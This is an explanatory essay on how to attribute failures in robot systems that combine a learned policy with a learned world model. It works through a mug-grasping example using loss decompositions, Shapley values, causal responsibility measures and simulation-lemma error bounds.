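# Tracing failures in robot systems that combine a policy with a learned world model

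## Robot policies, world models and the loop between them

Many robots, and some self-driving vehicles, now use two learned components: a policy, which chooses the machine's next action, and a world model, which predicts what that action will lead to. When such a machine fails, the fault may lie in the policy, in the world model, or in how the two interact. Engineers need to know which, because each fault needs a different repair. A weak policy may need more demonstrations or more practice, but if the world model is weak, it needs better data, and giving the policy more practice inside it may make matters worse.

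Suppose a robot arm at a kitchen counter is told to pick up a mug. The arm reaches, but the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the handle, and the mug doesn't move.

### The two components

In this arm, the policy receives the camera image, the joint positions and the instruction, and returns motor commands. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, write a policy as a probability distribution over the next $k$ actions, $p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation and $l$ is an optional instruction in words. Engineers call those $k$ actions a chunk. Some policies are small networks for a single task. Others, called vision-language-action models, start from a large network pretrained on images and text and learn to output actions. A planner, a search procedure that compares candidate actions and picks one, also counts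 as a policy.

A world model predicts what comes next from the current state or observation and an action. Given the current camera image and the command "five centimetres forward", it might return an image of the gripper beside the handle. The prediction can also be a compressed numerical code (a latent state) or a list of objects and their relations. Hou and colleagues require the prediction to change with the robot's action in a way that helps the robot decide, so their definition excludes a video generator that produces a convincing kitchen whatever the arm does. A hand-built simulator, such as a physics engine, also predicts the effects of actions, but people wrote its rules, whereas a learned world model gets its rules from recorded data.

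Neither the policy nor the world model has complete information about the situation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot's action changes the environment's true state and the robot receives only a partial observation of the result. For example, the camera shows the front of the mug but not its weight or whether the handle is wet. Some misses will therefore happen even when both components are good.

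A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state, and its return is the total reward collected along the way. For the mug, the reward might be 1 if the gripper holds it at the end and 0 otherwise, so the average return over many rollouts is the success rate. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, defines two versions of this average. In $\rho(\pi)$, the policy $\pi$ acts in the real environment. In $\hat\rho(\pi)$, the same policy acts in a world model, which in Yang's definition has three learned parts: the dynamics $\hat T$, the reward $\hat R$ and the distribution of tasks $\hat G$. Suppose the arm succeeds in nine out of ten simulated reaches and in five out of ten real ones. The gap could come from wrong physics, wrong scoring, or a set of simulated mugs unlike the ones on the counter.

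### What the world model is for

Robot builders use world models in three ways, and the missed mug poses a different question in each.

A world model can help choose actions at run time. For example, the policy proposes several reaches, the world model predicts where each would end, and the arm executes the one with the best predicted outcome. Hou and colleagues describe systems that rank a fixed policy's proposals in this way, and others that optimise the action sequence itself inside the model, a technique called model predictive control. When a system that ranks proposals misses, the list of proposals can help locate the fault. If the list includes a good reach, the ranking was wrong, and the world model or the scoring rule may be at fault. Otherwise, even a perfect world model could not have prevented the miss. This test is less clear for systems that optimise actions, because a search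 over many actions tends to find those whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good (model exploitation).

World models are also used to train policies. Physical practice is slow and breaks things, so the policy practises on rollouts generated by the world model, known as imagined experience. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) traces the approach to the Dreamer family of systems, which learn compact dynamics and improve their policies on imagined rollouts. After such training, the robot may run without the world model, so only the policy is present when the arm misses. The policy is at fault in the sense that it chose the action, but the world model may have rendered a firm grip whenever the gripper came near a handle, and the policy may have learned that getting near was enough. Identifying the source of the failure requires working out what the policy would have learned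 from an accurate world model. The policy can also cause gaps in what the world model learns. Hou and colleagues describe training schemes in which the policy's own rollouts become new training data for the world model, so if the policy never approaches a mug from the right, the world model does not learn what happens there.

Finally, engineers use world models to evaluate a finished policy without running it on a robot. A world model used this way can fail to predict the robot's failure but can't cause it. The engineers have to explain why the policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot, or the reverse. How much the mismatch matters depends on whether they need accurate success rates or only a ranking of policies. A model that overestimates every policy's success rate by the same amount still ranks the policies correctly.

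*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* points out that one trained network may fill several of these roles. A diagnosis that "the world model is inaccurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which role the model was filling at the time.

### Once round the loop

When a policy runs inside a world model, the policy receives an image and outputs an action, and the world model uses that image and action to predict the next image. The predicted image goes back to the policy, and the cycle repeats until the gripper closes. This is closed-loop operation, because each action depends on the latest observation. In open-loop operation, the actions come from a fixed list. Open-loop replay therefore cannot show how the policy would respond to a bad prediction, but it does keep the world model's mistakes from changing the actions.

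Suppose that at step 3 the world model draws the mug a centimetre too far left. The policy steers left, which is the right response to that image. This action takes the arm somewhere few recorded reaches went, so the world model's next prediction is worse. At step 12 the gripper closes on air. An engineer who looks only at step 12 sees that the policy grasped at nothing and the world model correctly showed an empty gripper, and so misses the world model's original error at step 3.

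Hou and colleagues warn that small modelling errors can accumulate and break control once a robot repeatedly acts on generated futures. A little arithmetic shows how. Run the same policy once in the world model and once in reality, and track the distance between the two grippers. Suppose that each step adds one millimetre of fresh prediction error and multiplies the distance already there by a factor $g$. After $n$ steps the two grippers are

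$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1}$$

millimetres apart. With $g = 1$, twenty steps give 20 millimetres, the size of the miss. With $g = 1.1$ they give 57. With $g = 0.9$ they give just under 9, and the distance never passes 10 however long the run. The world model adds the same millimetre per step in all three cases. What differs is $g$, which depends on the policy as well as on the physics: a policy that keeps steering back towards the handle draws both runs to the same place, while one that commits early to a fast swing lets them drift apart.

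Predicting several actions at once, as a chunk, is a common way to limit compounding error, according to Hou and colleagues. But an arm that executes a whole chunk before taking a new observation runs open loop during that time, so it cannot correct a mistake until the chunk ends.

Even in a real run, where camera images correct the robot's view of the scene at every step, a symptom can appear well after the fault that caused it. A gripper may grasp a mug slightly off centre, lift it without trouble, and drop it five seconds later when the arm turns.

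### Why learned parts are hard to blame

Software engineers encountered this problem before roboticists did. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captioned photographs using three learned components in sequence: a detector that listed objects, a language model that composed sentences from the list, and a ranker that picked the best sentence. The program captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The photograph contained no blender, but the detector had listed one with low confidence. The language model then composed an odd sentence about it, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the detector's low confidence. All three components contributed to the error, and Nushi and colleagues could not determine by inspection how much each had contributed.

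Repairing one component can also make the whole system worse. Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the detector had wrongly added a computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's list, the caption got worse because the language model added a person wearing the glasses, apparently because it rated a bear in glasses as unlikely. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, note that a learned component may learn to compensate for the usual mistakes in its input. The arm's policy could do the same. Suppose the policy takes the world model's forecast as an input, and the forecast always places the handle a centimetre too far left. Training on real grasps will teach the policy to aim a centimetre to the right of the forecast, so the arm will work. If someone then repairs the world model, the policy will still aim a centimetre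 to the right of the forecast, and the arm will start to miss.

Kästner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing specifications. In a program that computes taxes, each module's output is right or wrong for the input it received, so the fault is in the first module with a wrong output. No specification lists the correct motor command for every view of a mug, and many different reaches would work. A world model is somewhat easier to check, because its prediction can be compared with the real next image. But this comparison doesn't show which errors matter, since an error in the colour of the counter is harmless while the same number of wrong pixels at the edge of the mug's handle is not.

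Nushi and colleagues propose a method that has people correct one component's output and then reruns the rest, but it covers only systems without loops. A robot's policy and world model form a loop, so neither is upstream of the other. Unrolling the loop gives a long chain of time steps, but both components appear at every step, and correcting either one changes the inputs of everything after it.

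### When one network does both jobs

The method also assumes components with clear inputs and outputs, which a growing class of robot systems lacks. World-action models predict both the robot's future observations and its actions. *World Action Models*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, sorts them into cascaded and joint designs.

A cascaded model works in two stages. It generates a short video of the task going well, and a separate module then works out which motor commands would turn each frame into the next, a calculation called inverse dynamics. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write this as a product,

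$$p_{\text{plan}}(\hat o \mid o, l)\; p_{\text{idm}}(a \mid \hat o, o),$$

with $\hat o$ for the predicted frames. The video gives an investigator something to look at. If it shows the gripper closing beside the handle, the trouble began in the first stage. If it shows a clean grasp that the arm did not reproduce, suspicion moves to the second, though not conclusively, since the video may show a motion that no real arm could make. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the predicted frames and compares them with what the camera records during the movement. An alarm from such a system marks the moment when plan and reality part; by itself it does not say which stage was responsible.

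Splitting a cascaded model at the video also does not fully separate the policy from the world model. The first factor in the product, the video generator, contains no actions. It uses the instruction to determine what should happen, which is half of a policy's job, and predicts how the scene will look, which is a world model's job.

In a joint model even that seam goes. A single network outputs future frames and actions together, $p(o', a \mid o, l)$. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) interprets the design as an implicit simulator learned together with a policy. On paper one can always recover the two parts, since any joint distribution factors into $p(a \mid o, l)$, a policy, and $p(o' \mid o, a, l)$, a world model. The trouble is in the weights. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that in the joint design the error in the predicted frames also trains the part that produces actions.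 Retrain the network to draw mugs better and its reaches change too. An engineer cannot swap in a better world model and leave the policy as it was, because there is no separate policy to leave. (Some designs keep separate video and action networks that exchange information at many layers, which restores part of the boundary.)

Some systems produce no forecast to examine after a failure. *CSWAM* (2026) contrasts Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video and actions together but stops predicting video once deployed, with LingBot-VA 2.0, which keeps predicting video while the robot moves. If a robot running Fast-WAM misses a reach, there is a camera recording and a list of actions, but no predicted video to compare with the recording.

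Lu and colleagues see a case for training the policy and the world model separately, each on its own objective. They argue that joint training may encourage a network to generate overly optimistic futures that its own policy then exploits. They also note that a world model trained alone may predict futures that are visually impressive but useless for control.

### Everything else in the stack

Failures can also start outside the policy and the world model. A knocked camera shifts the mug's apparent position for both, so both may be working correctly on bad input. Image-only prediction also misses some information, including force and tactile signals, according to Wang and colleagues. Those signals matter most in the last centimetre of a grasp. A low-level controller then turns the policy's commands into motor currents, and if a worn joint stops short, the arm misses a handle that the policy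 aimed at correctly.

Delay can do the same. Large generative models refine their outputs over many passes, and the arm or the mug may have moved by the time the action arrives. The technology outlet The Decoder reports in *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* that DreamZero, a joint model, makes about seven predictions a second, compared with around fifty for traditional robot controllers. According to *WAMJET* (2026), the slow stage may be image encoding, the repeated refinement passes, action generation or the transfers between them, depending on the model and the hardware. An action that was right for the image the network received can be wrong for the scene 150 milliseconds later, and this error won't be visible in a log that pairs each image with its action but omits the times.

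A judge also has to decide whether the arm picked up the mug. The judge can be a person, a sensor or, increasingly, a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. Yang notes that robotics researchers often pair a video world model with such a network to rate the generated videos. The judge can be wrong about a mug half hidden behind the gripper, and its error rate may differ between generated and real footage. A policy that behaved identically in both settings would then look better in one than in the other.

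## Defining policy error, simulator error and their interaction

Suppose the team behind the kitchen arm installs a better world model and the success rate rises by 30 points. The same change might have added 50 points if the team had improved the planner first, so the 30-point gain can't be attributed to the world model alone. A useful definition of policy error or simulator error therefore has to specify both the part being assessed and the rest of the robot.

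### A wrong prediction and a changed outcome

A simulator error is a difference between the world model's prediction and what happens in the reference environment. The reference environment is whatever a study treats as the truth, either the real robot or a hand-built simulator standing in for it. The effect of a simulator error is the change it makes to the outcome. An error of any size can leave the outcome unchanged or make the run fail.

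Suppose a world model always draws the kitchen clock an hour fast. Every image it predicts is wrong, but its predicted success rates can all be exact if neither the arm's choices nor its score depend on the clock. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a model can give every policy its correct return even when its predicted next states have nothing in common with the true ones.

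They also prove the opposite case, using a planner with three actions whose true rewards are 0, 0 and $c$. The learned model's only mistake is to give the first action a reward of $\epsilon$ instead of 0. The planner takes the second action if the first action's predicted reward is above zero, and otherwise takes the third. It earns $c$ with the true rewards but nothing with the learned model, however small $\epsilon$ is. Few engineers would write that rule, but many robots have a similar one, such as a safety check that abandons a reach when the predicted risk of a collision passes a threshold. A planner that picks the policy with the best predicted return is much less fragile. If the model misjudges every policy's success rate by at most one percentage point, the policy it picks will have a success rate at most two points below the best available.

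So the effect of a simulator error depends on the planner, and no measure of prediction accuracy can stand in for it.

### Splitting the loss in two

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls the world model descriptive because it approximates what would follow from an action, and the planner normative because it chooses an action to meet an objective. The survey warns that treating the two as one obscures whether a failure began with wrong dynamics or with a wrong objective or poor search.

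Zhu and colleagues turn this distinction into a formula. They treat the planner as a fixed procedure that takes in a world and returns a policy. From the learned model it produces $\hat\pi$, and from the true dynamics it produces $\pi^\circ$. Both policies then act in the true world, where $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ and $J^*$ is the best return that any policy in an agreed class can reach. The total loss is

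$$R = J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{[J^* - J(\pi^\circ)]}_{A} + \underbrace{[J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)]}_{W}.$$

$A$ is the policy error, the loss that remains when the planner has a perfect world model. $W$ is the effect of the learned model, measured as the return the robot would gain if the true dynamics replaced it. Everything else must stay the same between the planner's run with the learned model and its run with the true dynamics, including the available actions, the computing budget and the distribution of random seeds. If the run with the true dynamics also had a longer search or an extra camera, $W$ would include gains unrelated to prediction.

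$A$ can't be negative, because $J^*$ is the best return in a class that includes $\pi^\circ$, but $W$ is negative when a wrong model helps a limited planner. Suppose the arm's planner looks ahead only to the grasp, not the lift. The learned model exaggerates how easily mugs slip, so the planner chooses a slow, firm grip, which happens to hold during the lift. Given the true dynamics, the same planner chooses a quick, light grip, and the arm drops more mugs. If the arm succeeds 60% of the time with the learned model, 50% with the true dynamics and 95% with the best policy, then $W$ is −10 points, $A$ is 45 and $R$ is 35. The policy error $A$ exceeds the total loss $R$ because the model's error offsets part of the policy error.

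Zhu and colleagues prove that records of the robot's ordinary runs cannot in general separate $A$ from $W$, so computing them requires a run with the true dynamics.

### Four success rates

Suppose the team can also build a better planner. The team then has four robots to test, with these invented success rates:

| | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Present planner | 40% | 70% |
| Better planner | 45% | 95% |

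Replacing both parts raises success from 40% to 95%, a gain of 55 points. How much of that gain is credited to each part depends on which one the team replaces first, even though the robots are the same. If the team replaces the model first, success rises to 70% and then to 95%, so the model gets credit for 30 points and the planner for 25. If the team replaces the planner first, success rises to 45% and then to 95%, so the planner gets credit for 5 points and the model for 50.

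The discrepancy is the interaction. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the standard formula for two factors. Writing $f_{11}$ for the result with both parts replaced, $f_{10}$ and $f_{01}$ for the results with one replaced, and $f_{00}$ for the original, the interaction is

$$f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00} = 95 - 70 - 45 + 40 = 20.$$

The better model alone adds 30 points, and the better planner alone adds 5. Using both adds 55, which is 20 more than the sum of the separate gains. One plausible reason is that the better planner compares longer sequences of actions, which helps little unless the model's predictions stay accurate for that long.

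If 95% is the best that any policy can do, then $W$ is 30 and $A$ is 25, the same as in the model-first order. The policy error $A$ therefore includes the whole interaction, with 5 points from improving the planner alone and 20 that require improving both parts. A team that improves the planner but keeps the learned model would gain at most 5 points, not 25.

The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same average to attribute an event to its causes, because a variable's contribution depends on which variables have already been counted. For the arm, the model's share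 is $(30 + 50)/2 = 40$ points and the planner's is $(25 + 5)/2 = 15$. The shares add up to 55, and each includes half of the interaction.

The average is fair, but it isn't a forecast. No replacement of the planner in this example gains 15 points; it gains 5 or 25. Quite different robots can also have the same Shapley values:

| Original | Model replaced | Planner replaced | Both replaced | Interaction | Shapley: model, planner |
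|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 45% | 95% | +20 | 40, 15 |
| 40% | 80% | 55% | 95% | 0 | 40, 15 |
| 40% | 90% | 65% | 95% | −20 | 40, 15 |

A team that replaces only the planner gains 5 points on the robot in the top row and 25 on the one in the bottom row. The negative interaction in the bottom row means that each repair adds 20 fewer points if the team has already made the other.

Researchers already run this kind of experiment on language-model agents, which have more parts. *CapaBench*, the benchmark in *Who's the MVP?* (2025), swaps test versions of an agent's modules in and out in every combination and computes Shapley values from the results. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five add-ons: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points. But adding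 planning to the agent with the other four add-ons lowered its score by 18 points, from 42% to 24%. Each score is based on 100 questions and is uncertain by eight to ten points, so the exact size of the fall means little. Still, the developer of that four-part agent needs to know about the fall, which the Shapley value mostly hides because it averages planning's effect over all combinations of the other add-ons.

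### When one repair is enough, and when it takes two

Success rates describe many runs. For a single failed run, suppose the team can replay it from the same start with the policy, the simulator or both repaired. Suppose also that the gripper tolerates errors of up to one centimetre.

In one run, the policy is off by 0.8 cm and the world model adds another 0.8 cm in the same direction, so the gripper misses by 1.6 cm. Correcting either error alone would have made the grasp succeed. In another run, each error is 1.5 cm. Correcting only one still leaves the gripper 1.5 cm off, which is too far for the grasp to succeed, so both errors would have to be corrected.

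Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use for such questions, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. When each error is 0.8 cm, both errors pass this test, because repairing either part while the other stays faulty turns failure into success. Each error therefore seems responsible for the whole failure, and the effects add up to two failures when there was one. If the other part is already repaired, each repair seems to do nothing, and the effects add up to zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same totals of two and zero for language-model agents that fail only when two separate steps go wrong.

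When each error is 1.5 cm, neither passes the but-for test because fixing either one alone would not prevent the failure, even though the two errors caused it. A team that tries one repair at a time would wrongly conclude that both parts are fine. Nushi and colleagues cite this situation, in which two entangled components improve only when both are fixed, as a reason to test combinations of repairs.

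Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, and their usual example is a forest fire. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) works through the version in which lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Only stopping both would have prevented the fire. Scholars disagree about what to call the cause. Under the definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first proposed, the lightning and the match are each a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the cause is the two together, and each is "part of a cause". *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably gets the logic backwards, and calls the two a joint cause only when the fire needs both. An engineer can ignore this dispute, because all sides agree on which combinations of repairs would have prevented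 the failure.

Shapley values give each fault one half whether the errors are 0.8 cm or 1.5 cm, so they don't distinguish the two runs. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a measure that does. A part's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that part. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so each has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. For the arm, each fault has responsibility 1 when the errors are 0.8 cm and 1/2 when they are 1.5 cm.

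Their measure can also fail to distinguish an indispensable repair from an interchangeable one, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out with a three-player example. Suppose the arm's camera is also faulty, and the grasp succeeds only if the team repairs the camera and at least one of the policy and the world model. Each part then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though only the camera repair is indispensable. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the camera and 1/6 each for the policy and the world model.

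A score computed from the replays alone cannot distinguish the two faults when one causes the failure before the other can take effect. Suppose the policy swings the arm into the mug at step 4 and knocks it over. Had the mug stayed upright, the world model would have misplaced the handle at step 9 and the gripper would have missed. Repairing either part alone leaves a failure, just as with the 1.5 cm errors, but here the misplaced handle played no part in what happened. Halpern lets the investigator hold other facts fixed as they were in the actual run. In that run, the gripper never closed beside a misplaced handle. If that fact is held fixed and the swing is removed, the failure disappears, so the swing counts as a cause. The handle prediction does not count as a cause whichever facts are held fixed, because the mug still falls if the swing remains. Chockler and Halpern would give the swing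 a responsibility of 1/2 and the handle prediction 0.

To apply this reasoning, the investigator needs a record of the order of events and a causal model of the run, but the size of that model is a practical obstacle. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause under Halpern's definition and shows that it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. A run of twenty steps has 40 variables if each step has one for the policy's output and one for the world model's.

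### Errors that cancel

Suppose the policy that has learned to compensate for its world model's misplaced handle succeeds 90% of the time with that model. Repairing either one alone lowers success to 30%, and repairing both raises it to 95%. Then $R$ is 5 points, the sum of $A = 65$ and $W = -60$, and the interaction is 125 points. Each fault's Shapley value is 2.5 points, so someone who saw only these averages would think both faults were nearly harmless.

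Retraining the policy on the repaired model is the natural remedy and will often work, but it can fail. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one learned model feeds another, and found cases where improving the first made the second worse even after retraining. In one of their illustrations, the improved model places points closer to their true positions, but those positions are harder to separate with a straight line, and the second model can only draw straight lines. In another, the second model could in principle use the better input but has only six training examples. The effect also appeared in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. Their analysis leaves out feedback loops, so it applies to robots only by analogy, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer such failures in a system with a loop.

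Wu and colleagues also considered two models that feed a third, and showed that the best version of one depends on the errors of the other. A team that calls a world model "better" therefore has to say what it is better for, and whether the team keeps the policy's old weights or retrains the policy after the swap. Keeping the weights and retraining are separate experiments, and $W$ can have opposite signs in them.

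### The failed run and the training behind it

If the arm used its world model only for training, swapping that model at run time has no effect, even when the policy learned its bad grasp from the model's errors.

The formula for $A$ and $W$ can cover this case if the fixed procedure is the whole of training, not just the planner's search. $W$ then compares a policy trained in the learned model with one trained in the true dynamics, using the same algorithm, amount of training and random seeds. Suppose they succeed 40% and 70% of the time, respectively. The world model's effect is then zero at run time and 30 points in training. These numbers are consistent because the fault was in the policy at the time of the miss but came from training in the world model.

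A policy can also cause errors in the world model. Suppose a planner's world model predicts the wrong position for handles seen from the right because the policy that gathered its data never approached from there. When the robot misses a handle, the immediate cause is the model's prediction, but if the team corrects the model and keeps collecting data the same way, a similar error may return at the next retraining.

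Halpern separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. The four success rates in the invented example support only general claims. A world model that lowers the arm's success rate by 30 points on average may still have predicted perfectly on a particular run, so finding out what caused a failure on that run requires replaying it.

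Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the separate question of whether the engineers should have known better. They define it as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected, given what that person believed before acting. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if he had no idea of the side effect. Blame for a world model's error can be assessed from the beliefs of the people who chose its training data, since the model itself has no such beliefs.

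### One network with both jobs

The definitions so far assume that someone can replace the world model with the true dynamics. A joint world-action model has no separate world model to replace. *Agentic World Modeling* argues that the roles of model and planner remain distinct even when they train together. That distinction is enough to define a simulator error, since the predicted images can still be compared with the real ones, but defining $W$ also requires keeping the planner fixed while its world changes.

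One substitute is to overwrite the network's predicted images with correct ones and see whether its actions improve. But the correct future depends on the action, which the network has not yet produced, so the investigator has to choose one first and thereby makes part of the policy's decision. Another substitute is to retrain the network on better video, but this changes the actions directly as well as the predictions. Both experiments can be worth running, but they measure the effect of that particular change on the whole system, which is not enough evidence to report it as "the world model's share".

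### Better than what?

Every number above depends on a comparison that somebody chose. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the question "why is US growth 2%?", whose answer depends on whether the questioner expected 5% or is thinking of a country whose economy is shrinking.

In the invented example, the interaction of 20 points depends on which better planner is used. Suppose another team builds one that succeeds 60% of the time with the learned model and 80% with the true dynamics. The interaction is then $80 - 70 - 60 + 40 = -10$ points. The two repairs now overlap instead of reinforcing each other, even though the present planner and the learned model have not changed.

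The policy error $A$ also depends on its baseline. If the agreed class of policies grows to include ones that use touch sensors, and the best of them succeeds every time, $A$ rises from 25 points to 30 although the robot has not changed. $W$ stays at 30 because it does not depend on $J^*$. $W$ is therefore easier to report, though it still depends on the planner and the reference environment. If the "true dynamics" are a hand-built simulator with the wrong friction, $W$ measures the distance to that simulator.

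Every learned world model falls short of a perfect one, so Lee and colleagues suggest a milder kind of baseline, which weights each alternative by how often it occurs. They note that oxygen is a cause of every forest fire, but people rarely mention it because it is almost never absent. For the arm, this would mean comparing the prediction in the failed run with the predictions the same model usually makes. Suppose the model is always half a centimetre off and the arm normally copes. That error may turn out to be a cause of the miss if the baseline is a perfect model, but it is normal for this model, so under the milder baseline the team should look at what else was different that day.

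## What theory proves about locating a fault

A policy's transfer gap is the difference between its return in the world model and its return in the reference environment. For the arm that succeeds in nine out of ten simulated reaches and five out of ten real ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. An exact formula divides that gap among the world model's individual mistakes. However, ordinary records of the robot's runs are not, in general, enough to determine how much repairing the world model would improve real success.

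### Adding up one-step errors

A run can be real for its first $t$ steps and then continue inside the world model. The whole run is imagined if the switch comes at the start, and real if it comes at the end. Moving the switch one step later replaces one predicted transition with a real one. Adding up the resulting changes in return, from the first step to the last, gives the difference between the real and the imagined return.

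Zhu and colleagues write the sum as

$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r - \hat r + \sum_{s'} \big(P(s') - \hat P(s')\big)\, \hat V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's real return, $\hat J(\pi)$ is its return in the world model, and $H$ is the number of steps. At each step, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the true and predicted rewards, and $P(s')$ and $\hat P(s')$ are the true and predicted probabilities that the next state is $s'$. $\hat V_{t+1}(s')$ is the return the world model predicts from $s'$ onwards. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in real runs.

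For example, suppose the gripper is beside the handle and about to close. The world model gives the grip a 90% chance of holding, but the true chance is 60%. The model also predicts that the arm will finish the task every time after a firm grip but only 20% of the time after a slip, so a firm grip raises the predicted success rate by 80 percentage points. The error contributes $(0.6 - 0.9) \times (1 - 0.2) = -0.24$. If the arm gets into this position in half of its real runs, this error makes the world model overestimate the success rate by 12 percentage points.

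An error adds nothing to the sum if the policy never reaches the place where it occurs, or if the outcome doesn't depend on it, as with the kitchen clock that the world model renders an hour fast. Errors can also cancel. If the world model underestimates the chance of success with mugs on a wet counter, and that error offsets a 12-point error in the other direction, the predicted success rate is exactly right even though both predictions are wrong.

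### How large the gap can get

The formula requires the true probabilities, but a team that knows only a limit on the world model's errors can still calculate the largest possible gap. The usual measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The total variation for the grip is 0.3.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ per step, the predicted reward is never wrong by more than $e_r$, and the predicted transition probabilities are never wrong by more than $e_p$ in total variation. Then

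$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le H e_r + \frac{H(H-1)}{2} R_{\max}\, e_p .$$

In a ten-step run, a wrong transition after the first step can affect the rewards of up to nine later steps, one after the second step can affect up to eight, and so on. These numbers add up to 45, or $H(H-1)/2$ for a run of $H$ steps. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the model makes no reward error and its transition error is 1%, the predicted return can differ from the real return by up to 0.45, out of a maximum return of 10.

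If a run scores 1 when the arm picks up the mug and 0 when it doesn't, the limit on the gap between predicted and real success is lower. Over ten steps, nine transitions with 1% error each can create a gap of at most 9 points. Conversely, a 40-point gap over ten steps proves that the world model's transition error averages at least 4.4% in the states the arm actually visits, provided that the scoring and starting positions are the same in both settings.

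Bounds of this kind go back to the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, used it for an algorithm that learns to act well in an unknown environment by building a model of the parts it has visited. They showed that the model predicts a policy's return over $T$ steps to within $\epsilon$ if the error in each transition probability is of the order of $(\epsilon / (N T G))^2$, where $N$ is the number of states and $G$ is the largest possible return. Halving the permitted error in the return therefore cuts the permitted error in each probability to a quarter. Their proof sets aside paths with very rare transitions, since few runs follow them. On the remaining paths, a small error in each probability changes the probability of the whole path by only a small proportion.

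The bound with $H(H-1)/2$ is close to the true worst case for short runs but far too high for long ones. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof counts a new error at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. By not counting those runs again, they obtained the exact worst case, which is 0.438 instead of 0.45 in the ten-step example. A controller that issues fifty commands a second takes 200 steps in four seconds. With a 1% error per step, the usual bound for a run of that length is 199 out of a possible return of 200, and the exact worst case is 113, which is still more than half.

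Lobel and Parr's result shows that no better bound of this type is possible, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how the world model is trained. Another response is to keep imagined runs short. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some systems imagine fewer than ten steps at a time because the error grows with the square of the run's length.

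Total variation is also a poor measure of error in a kitchen because it ignores distance. If the world model predicts that the mug will stand exactly 30.0 cm from the edge and it stands at 30.1, the total variation is 1, the same as if the model had predicted that the mug would be on the floor. Zhu and colleagues give a version that uses distance instead, but it holds only if the predicted return changes gradually with position. That condition can fail at the edge of a handle, where one millimetre can separate a grip from a miss.

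All these limits have to hold for every action the policy might take, whereas a team normally measures its world model on recorded data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a bound for that situation:

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

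Here each step's reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. $\epsilon_m$ is the model's average error on the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is a limit on how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both are measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, the return of a run cannot exceed 10. Suppose that in one situation the old policy reached from the left 50% of the time and from the right otherwise, and the new policy reaches from the left 53% of the time. The term for the change of policy is then 10.8, which is more than the largest possible return, so the bound gives no guarantee even if the world model is perfect on the data. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the new policy close to the old one can also defeat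 the purpose of training, which is usually to improve on the old policy quickly.

### Why ordinary records can't settle blame

The transfer gap is the difference in one policy's performance between two worlds. $W$, the effect of the world model, is the difference in real-world performance between a policy planned with the learned model and one planned with the true dynamics. The robot never runs the second policy, so its records may contain no information about how well that policy would perform.

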